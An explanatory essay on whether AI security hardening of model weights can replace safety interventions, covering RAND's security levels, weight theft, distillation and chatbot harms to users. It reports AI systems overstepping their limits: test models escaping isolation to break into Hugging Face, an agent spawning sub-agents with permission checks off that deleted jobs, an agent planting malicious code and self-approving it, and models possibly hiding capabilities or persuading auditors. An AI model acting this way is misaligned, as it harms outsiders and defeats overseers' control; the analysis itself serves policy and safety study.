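# Can AI security measures replace AI safety interventions?

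## The question and the argument

AI security and AI safety both address the risks of advanced AI. Security hardening makes an AI system, or the computers it runs on, harder to steal, alter or disrupt. A safety intervention reduces the harm the system does to people or to society, whether or not anyone attacks it. Governments and AI companies pursue both, often through the same laws and institutions. Whether one can replace the other matters in practice, because a government that has protected its country's AI laboratories against theft may believe it has also partly protected citizens from harm caused by the laboratories' products. It may also believe that theft is less worrying if the products are safe.

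Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into the network of a leading AI company and copies the files that make up its best model. The company's copy still works, and its customers notice nothing. The service can now run the model on its own machines for purposes the company forbids, and the company cannot cut it off. Such files have already leaked. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. It cites press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. It is less clear whether any state has obtained a model through espionage. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing from US AI companies in this way, though this is an opinion rather than a finding.

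The contrasting case is a lawsuit before a court in San Francisco. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 27 October. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, they allege that OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote a day-by-day schedule that took her from 400 milligrams a day of her anti-seizure drug to zero in about 25 days, and that it at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and the chatbot and found that she had expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times. The medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI called the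 case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it involved an older model, since withdrawn. No court has ruled on the allegations.

None of these accounts involves an intruder. Wan was an ordinary user of a working product, and stronger protection of OpenAI's servers would not have changed what she read. Her parents' lawyers object to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which make refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm limit that users cannot override but give guidance on medical advice lower authority. The complaint argues that advice on medication deserved the same limit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

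### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so one from two years ago may be ordinary now. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they encode its capabilities. Training is expensive. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model is much cheaper, and RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Someone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, which an expert might be able to infer from the weights. A letter that Senator Banks's office (2026) released in April compares stealing weights to stealing a finished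 product rather than a blueprint.

Most users have no access to a model's weights. They use a hosted model, which the developer runs on servers it controls, through an app or a programming interface. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. RAND's researchers point out that securing particular copies of such a model no longer has any value.

Safeguards are the safety interventions that apply to a model in use. Some are trained into the model's weights, so that it declines certain requests or answers them in a certain way. Others, such as input and output filters and account monitoring, run on the developer's servers around the model. OpenAI has said that it trains its models to direct people who express an intent to harm themselves towards help, and to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", according to ARY News' *ChatGPT sued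 for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). It has also described notifying the police when a conversation suggests an imminent risk to others. Safeguards can fail even when no one is trying to defeat them. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company said that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, according to Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025).

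Developers make most of the decisions. They train the model, guard the weights, set the safeguards and choose whom to serve. Governments can require or help with security measures and safety interventions, and they can also take a model out of use. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, refers to the US administration's suspension of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were offline worldwide for 18 days that month because of the government. Users can cause harm by using a working system for harmful ends, or the system can harm them.

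### The five premises

The argument against treating security and safety as interchangeable has five premises.

1. Security hardening works by blocking attackers.
2. Much harm to individuals and society involves no attacker on the system, or comes from users whom the developer permits to use it.
3. Hardening therefore leaves that harm in place.
4. Safeguards on a hosted model do not bind a thief who holds the weights.
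5. A policy that credits one kind of measure as the other therefore leaves a gap.

The claim about attackers matches how security researchers specify their work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework for weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It defines five levels of protection and matches each to a class of adversary, from the least capable to the most. An organisation using the framework asks what it would take to secure a given asset against an adversary of a given capability, a question it can't answer without assuming an adversary. RAND's report on weights covers their theft, copying and mimicry, and describes misuse of legitimate access as an important problem outside its scope.

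Premise 2 covers two sorts of harm. The first is harm with no hostile party, as the Wan family alleges. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives a plainer example, in which a language model offers wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data and a user relies on it. A model can also do harm by being agreeable. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* reports a study in *Science* in which 11 models sided with the user 49 per cent more often than people did. The article adds that this does not prove what caused Wan's death. An intrusion alarm has nothing to detect in conversations like these. The second sort of harm is misuse, in which the user is hostile but has legitimate access. Someone with a paid account who asks for help with a fraud has attacked a victim but has not broken into the AI system.

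If hardening only blocks attackers, it cannot address either sort. But a company might install detailed logging to catch intruders and then discover from the same logs that a user is in distress, in which case hardening would have reduced some harm as a side effect. Whether premise 3 holds strictly or only for the most part depends on how common such overlaps are and how much they matter.

Premise 4 covers the reverse question of what safeguards do for security. The thief in the opening example escapes the filters and the account monitoring, because they run on the developer's servers. The trained refusals are part of the stolen weights, but the thief can retrain the model to remove them. RAND's researchers judge it "eminently feasible" to abuse a model without restrictions or monitoring once an attacker has the weights. That judgement would need revising if developers could build models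 with high tamper resistance, which stay harmless even after someone with the weights tries to retrain them.

Someone who wants a model's capabilities without its safeguards doesn't have to steal the weights. They can use distillation, which means querying the model many thousands of times and training another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA) warned that six China-based companies had extracted capabilities from leading American models in this way. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that two congressmen investigating the practice have said the resulting models could reach American companies and consumers without the safeguards of the originals. Distillation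 also makes it hard to separate attackers from users, because the attacker obtains everything by asking the model questions, as a customer does.

The conclusion in premise 5 is about crediting one measure as the other, which means treating them as substitutes, so that more of the first makes the second less needed for the same result. A legislature would do this if it required strong protection of weights and then regarded its duty to chatbot users as partly met. A regulator would do the reverse if it relaxed its requirements for building security because a model was very good at refusing harmful requests. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compares focusing only on misuse of AI to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. The comparison is about misuse and malfunction rather than theft, but the reasoning has the same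 form. Premise 5 leaves open how large the gap is and whether a government short of money or time could reasonably accept it.

### Three answers

People who have thought about the relation between the two kinds of measure tend towards one of three views.

- **The two are distinct and both needed.** Lin and colleagues hold that safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack, and that a trustworthy system requires both.
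- **Security comes first, or covers what matters most.** On this view the gravest danger from AI is a hostile state with frontier capabilities, so a country should put its national security posture (its overall readiness to deter, resist and recover from hostile acts) ahead of other work on AI risk.
- **The line is too blurred to carry policy.** Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, describes safety as a "boundary object", a notion that different groups can share loosely without agreeing on what it means.

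The worry behind the security-first view is easy to find in Washington. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee that the United States was in no position to protect its model weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them. *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, records the remark. It supports urgency about protecting weights, but he did not claim that protecting them would deal with other harms.

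### Why the question became pressing

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and critics asked whether its work would narrow too. Over the following year and a half, evidence of both kinds of harm accumulated. The Raine family sued in August 2025. Business Standard reports that in July 2026 a Florida pastor, Scott Winters, alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking medical care before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. By the end of October eight states had filed separate suits over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, including teenagers, according to Reuters reporting cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

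Another incident in July 2026 fits neither of the opening cases. OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models in what it described as "a highly isolated environment". *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (Satter, 2026) reports that the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in pursuit of the test's goal. Hugging Face had an intruder, but OpenAI did not, because the system that caused the damage was the one it was testing. Containing such a model requires many of the tools of security hardening, used against the system inside rather than attackers outside.

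The incident prompted ten representatives from both parties to urge House leaders in September to take up legislation on AI "oversight, security, and transparency". They complained that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its models had broken into another company. That same week, President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* cites a poll in which 56 per cent of voters in the November midterms said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

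Security measures have better odds than safety measures in the new Congress. Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, expects a standalone AI bill to struggle against a presidential veto. But he lists protecting model weights among the measures popular in both parties, and thinks some of these might attract 70 to 90 of the Senate's 100 votes. If he is right, legislators may well act against theft before they act on harm to users, and will then have to decide how far the measures against theft also prevent that harm.

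## Security hardening: what it protects, and from whom

If Congress acts first against the theft of AI models, how much chatbot users benefit will depend on what the security measures protect and whom they stop. Information security has standard terms for both.

Security hardening has three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something. Integrity means that only authorised people can change it. Availability means that authorised people can use it when they need to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers from the most capable states, adopts all three.

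An attacker who steals a model's weights breaches its confidentiality, and one who secretly alters the model after training to serve their own purposes breaches its integrity. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its working systems come from a specific set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), digital signing introduced for the project has so far caught one rare, harmless glitch. An attacker can also compromise a model's availability by shutting down the servers or destroying its only copy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief* to keep backups so that they can restore a model after corruption, tampering or loss.

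A security problem has three elements: an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to take, alter or disrupt it, and a vulnerability that gives the adversary a way in. An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 had all three. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on a company document, describes how contractors at data-labelling firms (the adversary) exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform (the vulnerability) to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The asset was access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the public. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that the contractors had not accessed model weights or customer data.

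### Three meanings of "security"

"Security" can mean the security of an AI system, a state or a person. Hardening protects the security of an AI system. A state is secure if it can withstand hostile acts, mainly by other states. People are secure if they are safe from violence, fraud, persecution and similar harm.

A system, a state and the people affected by them don't always gain or lose security together. A government that uses a well-guarded model to monitor dissidents has a secure system, and may believe it has made the state more secure, but the dissidents are less secure than before. Anthropic says it has shut down attempts to use Claude for state surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). In the espionage case that opened the argument, by contrast, the system and the state lose security while the company's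 customers notice nothing.

The term "AI security" covers more than hardening. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses it for work where cybersecurity and AI meet, including protecting weights, testing whether models make cyberattacks more likely, using AI to defend computer networks, and containing AI agents that might be malicious. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a command line.) Testing and containment reduce harm done by the model itself, so an "AI security" budget may pay for some safety interventions. Gekker and colleagues note that some people stretch the term further to cover AI's whole role in national strategy, but they mostly leave that sense aside.

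### RAND's five levels

AI companies and their critics mostly describe the strength of weight security in terms that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), each with all the capabilities of the classes below it. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each attack was for each class on a scale from 1 to 5.

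These scores determine the five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A measure against an attack belongs to the lowest level whose corresponding attackers score above 1 for that attack. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers whose attacks have no particular target (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, software updates, basic staff training |
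| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees (OC3) | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, software interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, monitoring of suppliers |
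| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Isolated weight storage, limits on data output built into hardware, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on hardware and software suppliers |

The threat model first includes insiders at SL3, though RAND's researchers call them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Measures against insiders also work against outsiders, because a hacker who has taken over an employee's account looks like an employee. The main remedy is to let fewer people access the weights directly and to give everyone else an interface that lets them run the model but not copy it.

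From SL4 upwards, companies can no longer rely on software alone. Hardware can, for example, limit how fast data leaves the building. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte at one megabyte per second takes more than 11 days. If the cable physically can't carry more, even a thief who controls every computer inside has to wait, which gives the defenders time to notice. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. Because states know of vulnerabilities that nobody else has found, RAND's benchmarks require more independent layers of defence at higher levels: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

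Strengthening one security measure doesn't make up for the lack of another. A company with excellent protection against malicious code can still lose its model weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten second copy. RAND's researchers conclude that defences have to cover the whole range of attacks. If security measures can't replace one another, they probably can't replace safety interventions, which have a different aim, though this is an analogy and not a proof.

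The levels rest on expert judgement. The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company had to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

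### Where developers stand in 2026

No leading developer claims to be able to stop a determined state. Anthropic introduced its current standard, ASL-3, in May 2025 to protect weights against "non-state threat actors". That month it also narrowed the standard by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which sets out the protections that the company's models need as they become more capable. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard covers. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim falls somewhat short of that level.

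*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* keeps these limits. It describes ASL-3 as covering criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new attack chains. Anthropic says no frontier developer has security that covers those attackers. The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, lists of permitted software and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how complete the protection is.

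*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an independent analysis from 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. According to the analysis, Anthropic has taken some steps towards SL4, such as limiting outgoing data, though it enforces those limits in the network and SL4 would require them in hardware. The lapses listed include a hacker reportedly getting into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and Anthropic accidentally exposing source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, in March 2026. Because the analysis is based on published documents and press reports, it can't show how well the controls work. But both the analysis and Anthropic's own account conclude that present defences don't reliably stop states, which is the most important point for national security.

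The greatest concern in the analysis is models that customers never see. For research, companies keep versions that have no safeguards and versions trained to misbehave. Someone who stole one of these would have no safeguards to remove. The analysis recommends protecting the riskier internal models against at least OC4 attackers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, already calls for additional protection during development once a model reaches "Critical" capability, but a company may never test whether an internal variant has reached that level.

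Anthropic's August report gives three reasons why protecting weights is also getting harder. New computing capacity comes from suppliers with uneven security, and attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences. Developers also make theft more attractive when they close easier routes to a model's capabilities, for example by checking customers more strictly or making distillation harder. Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

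### Work towards the highest level

The main effort to reach SL5 is the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project brings together decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders. It wrote the draft standard of March 2026. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore starts with what takes longest, such as new buildings and chips.

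Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts with years to work, up to $1 billion, and skills years ahead of public knowledge. They propose a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the systems that directly use the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which run only code that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single building, and its outgoing connection is too slow to carry the weights out. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. These limits might rule out training a model across several sites, which developers may want to do. Staff fall into five tiers of vetting and monitoring. Only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they must work in pairs.

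In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether long-distance links can be secure against a state. An attacker can also plant training data that later makes the model misbehave, and no one has a reliable way to detect it when the attacker is sophisticated.

Anthropic has tested parts of this approach. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure lost productivity, but it had done little work on physical security to match. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

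A government that paid for SL5 would mainly be protecting models that the public, including people like Bowen Wan, doesn't use. Thiergart and colleagues design their isolated network for development, training and use within the company. Their main case is a developer close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using a model for its own research than from selling access to it. A model that serves millions of customers needs a connection to them, and RAND's researchers thought more research was needed to make such a connection compatible with SL5.

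### What the field wants next

Gekker and colleagues published their agenda in July 2026. They interviewed senior experts, had 14 workshop participants score possible projects for importance, and asked seven more experts how hard each project would be. They ranked the projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which accounts for the effort needed and how much others are already doing.

A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance, followed by sharing threat intelligence and incident reports, and then by rules on what AI agents may do in outside systems. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights ranked eighth. The other five in the top ten were AI that writes more secure code, public-private partnerships, security audits of AI companies, mathematical proof that a system has certain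 security properties, and a framework for managing risk from agents.

The ranking by cost-effectiveness is very different, with only information sharing and the framework for agents appearing in both top tens. An open library of security tools and guidance ranks first, followed by specifications for red-teaming (simulated attacks by friendly experts) and incident response plans.

Three of the ten most important projects deal with what AI systems themselves might do. The proofs, for example, are meant to rule out "dangerous or unaligned" actions such as a model copying itself out of the company. Security specialists have therefore begun to count the model among possible adversaries. But neither list has a project on chatbots that give bad advice or encourage self-harm. The closest proposal, ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness, is to study how particular AI capabilities could affect society.

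Some of the authors would benefit if others took their advice. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security audits to AI companies and governments, and another author co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Because so few people took part, the rankings are best read as the considered opinion of some specialists.

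### Hardening within a national security posture

A national security posture combines deterrence, resistance and recovery. Hardening AI companies helps with resistance. The deterrence strategy that Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked first would work by convincing other states that theft or sabotage would do them more harm than good. Incident response plans would help with recovery.

Export controls, another part of the security posture, restrict which countries can buy advanced chips or use certain models. Hardening makes these controls more effective, because a rival that can steal a model doesn't need permission to use it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats a US export-control directive on AI models as a sign of how much control the US government can exert over a company that opens powerful capabilities to the public.

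Governments also want to know what a model can do before others get it. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that a US order of 2 June 2026 covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, which officials measure with a classified benchmark. Cheap open-weight models and small specialised ones, including those that may spread into healthcare and finance, fall below the order's threshold for now. That threshold makes sense if the worry is cyberattacks, but a small medical model that falls below it can still give a patient the wrong dose.

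Defending infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals is a separate task. A well-protected AI company doesn't make a hospital's computers any safer from a criminal using a model that anyone can download. Infrastructure security also isn't a good standard for AI companies to copy. US intelligence agencies judge that several foreign services can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and RAND's researchers conclude that the security requirements in those sectors don't reliably keep states out. In an essay for the think tank IFP, researchers behind RAND's framework propose protecting America's strategic interests with a national "sprint" to SL5. Whether such work should come before other AI policy is disputed.

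### Whom hardening stops

Although states get much of the attention, security hardening also protects against attackers who need no state backing. SL1 to SL3 deal with these attackers, including thieves, industrial spies and resentful employees, and present defences are built for them. A company at SL3 is better protected against its own disgruntled staff than against a foreign intelligence service.

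Hardening also protects users' private data from intruders. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a criminal who broke into the stored conversations could blackmail them. Encryption and access controls can protect both these records and model weights. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to draw on their compliance with privacy and health-data laws, such as the EU's GDPR and the US's HIPAA.

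Some controls prevent mistakes too. The Forum recommends that two or more administrators approve critical actions, partly because this catches negligent errors. An accident at Anthropic, also described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, shows the need for such controls. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, so availability suffered without an attacker. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because the company's monitoring did not cover the agents. Anthropic says new controls would very likely have prevented the bypass. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes further controls to stop employees from accidentally running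 agents with weaker protections.

Premise 1, that hardening works by blocking attackers, is therefore too narrow, because hardening prevents unauthorised access, change and disruption whatever their cause. The corrected premise is more favourable to critics of the argument, since it includes some accidents. But the step to premise 3 still holds for the central cases, because a customer's conversation with a working chatbot is authorised from beginning to end.

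Another failure at Anthropic shows that protection against intruders does little when the people involved have authorized access. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) calls this the most serious disclosure in the August report. Roughly 50,000 contractors were involved, and only the contracting firms had vetted them. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Stronger security around the model weights would not have closed this gap, because the contractors were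 allowed to use the models.

### What a perfectly secured model can still do

Suppose that hardening succeeds completely. Nobody steals or alters the weights, nobody breaks into the developer's systems or a user's account, no attack interrupts the service, and the model never exceeds the access its operators have given it. The model can still:

- **Give a user false or dangerous advice**, for example on how to stop taking a medicine.
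- **Worsen a user's state of mind**, by encouraging delusions, dependence or self-harm.
- **Help a permitted user to harm others.** Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious uses of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and finds that sophisticated cyberattacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers".
- **Serve its developer or a government against people**, for example in surveillance or covert propaganda, if those in charge of the model approve.
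- **Attack outsiders through access that its operators gave it.** In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access allowed. In ten runs the models acted against real targets on the live internet. In one, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change.
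- **Treat people who never use it unfairly**, for example by rejecting qualified job applicants because of a bias in its training data.
- **Reveal personal information** that it learned in training to a user who asks for it.
- **Harm society through the sum of permitted uses**, for example by filling public debate with convincing falsehoods or by displacing workers faster than they can find other jobs.

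## Safety interventions: harm to individuals and to society

A perfectly secured model can still harm people in four ways: it can fail in ordinary use, a permitted user can use it to harm others, it can pursue aims nobody intended, or many small effects can add up across a society. A safety intervention has to match the way the harm arises. Training a chatbot to respond better to suicidal users, for example, does not stop a fraudster from using it to write convincing letters.

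### Failure in ordinary use

A system can do harm while every part of it works as designed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws this lesson from disasters in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. One of its AI examples is a program that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. The program estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Because Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, it underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that using cost as the measure would introduce it.

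The clearest recent case is the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users. The claims in the lawsuits over the deaths of Adam Raine and Bowen Wan are still allegations, but OpenAI has published figures of its own. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, covering psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and then trained the model to follow them. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's. OpenAI also made changes outside the model, such as adding reminders to take breaks and moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

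The update seems to have improved the model's answers considerably. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. An automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations scored the new model 91 per cent compliant with OpenAI's guides, up from 77 per cent for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI estimates that, in live use, answers falling short of its guides became 65 per cent rarer in conversations about suicide and self-harm and about 80 per cent rarer in those involving emotional reliance.

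But OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and produced the estimates. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. More importantly, OpenAI measured the answers, not what happened to the people who read them. Kroll and colleagues criticise this kind of testing in general, arguing that good model scores are necessary but that safety depends on the whole system of people, products and organisations around the model.

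The intervention is also narrow. Its three areas do not include advice on medication, and the default model that OpenAI retrained is not the one Wan's parents blame. Whether ChatGPT has become safer therefore depends on the user and the conversation.

### How a rare event becomes a large number

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. At the time ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*. The multiplication is simple:

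800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

People in the field say that a harm occurs "at scale" when even a low rate affects a large number of people. A doctor who saw 1,000 people a week would, at the same rate, meet one or two who showed these signs, while more than a million ChatGPT users show them each week. All of them are authorised users having authorised conversations. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent, or 1.2 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

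The 1.2 million people are at risk, but this does not mean that ChatGPT has harmed them. Most would presumably have been in distress without it, and some may have found its answers helpful. The estimate is also uncertain, because searching a very large population for rare events produces many false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who showed no signs of suicidal intent, it would add almost 800,000 people to the count, or two thirds of the published figure. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its numbers considerably, and says it accepts some false positives to miss fewer people.

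Estimating the harm also requires knowing how often people at risk receive a bad answer. OpenAI reported how much that rate fell in live use, but not what it was before the update. If one in 100 of the 1.2 million had received a dangerous answer each week before the update, 12,000 people would have been affected, and a 65 per cent reduction would leave 4,200. If the rate had been one in 10,000, the reduction would leave 42. The test score of 91 per cent can't be used to estimate the rate, because OpenAI chose test conversations that its models were likely to handle badly.

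### Misuse by permitted users

Some users who intend harm have authorized access, such as those behind the state surveillance attempts that Anthropic says it shut down. People running influence operations are another example. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that both political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to converse with the public by text.

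Developers try to prevent misuse with trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. A filter is usually a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those in forbidden categories. Filters work best on content that is dangerous whoever asks for it, such as instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. They work less well against influence operations, because a persuasive message about immigration may read the same whether it comes from a registered party or a foreign intelligence service. Account monitoring can pick up other signs, such as one customer running hundreds of fake personas.

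The industry's policies treat these measures as separate from security. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the documents in which twelve AI companies say how they will manage catastrophic risk. In the scheme they use, a complete framework specifies both "containment measures", which stop a model from being stolen or from copying itself to outside systems, and "deployment measures", which stop people from misusing it.

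It is hard to measure how much misuse the safeguards prevent. A company can't count the abusive accounts it misses, and a customer who loses one account may open another or switch to an open-weight model. Filters also work only when they are running, and Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover its contractors for almost a year.

### Aims that nobody intended

A misaligned model can cause harm even when its user is neither hostile nor mistaken. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while pursuing the goal of a test. The main intervention against such behaviour is to test models before release and make release depend on the results.

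Company frameworks make conditional promises. The company measures a sign of danger, such as how well the model can carry out a cyberattack. If the result passes a threshold, the company must put safeguards of a specified strength in place before going further. If it can't do so, it should pause.

Few companies had made promises as firm as this when Stelling and colleagues assessed them. They scored each company's framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. For the risk that people lose control of a model, most described research they hoped to do rather than measures they would take. The scores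 cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to.

Testing has its own weakness, since a sufficiently capable model might hide what it can do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned system could also use persuasion on its auditors. The July incident happened during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

### Small effects that add up

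Some harm has no obvious victim. A technology that slightly shifts many people's opinions does little harm to any one of them, but it may change the result of a close vote. Hackenburg and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, have produced some of the best evidence on whether AI could do this. Their study, first published in June 2026, includes four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion.

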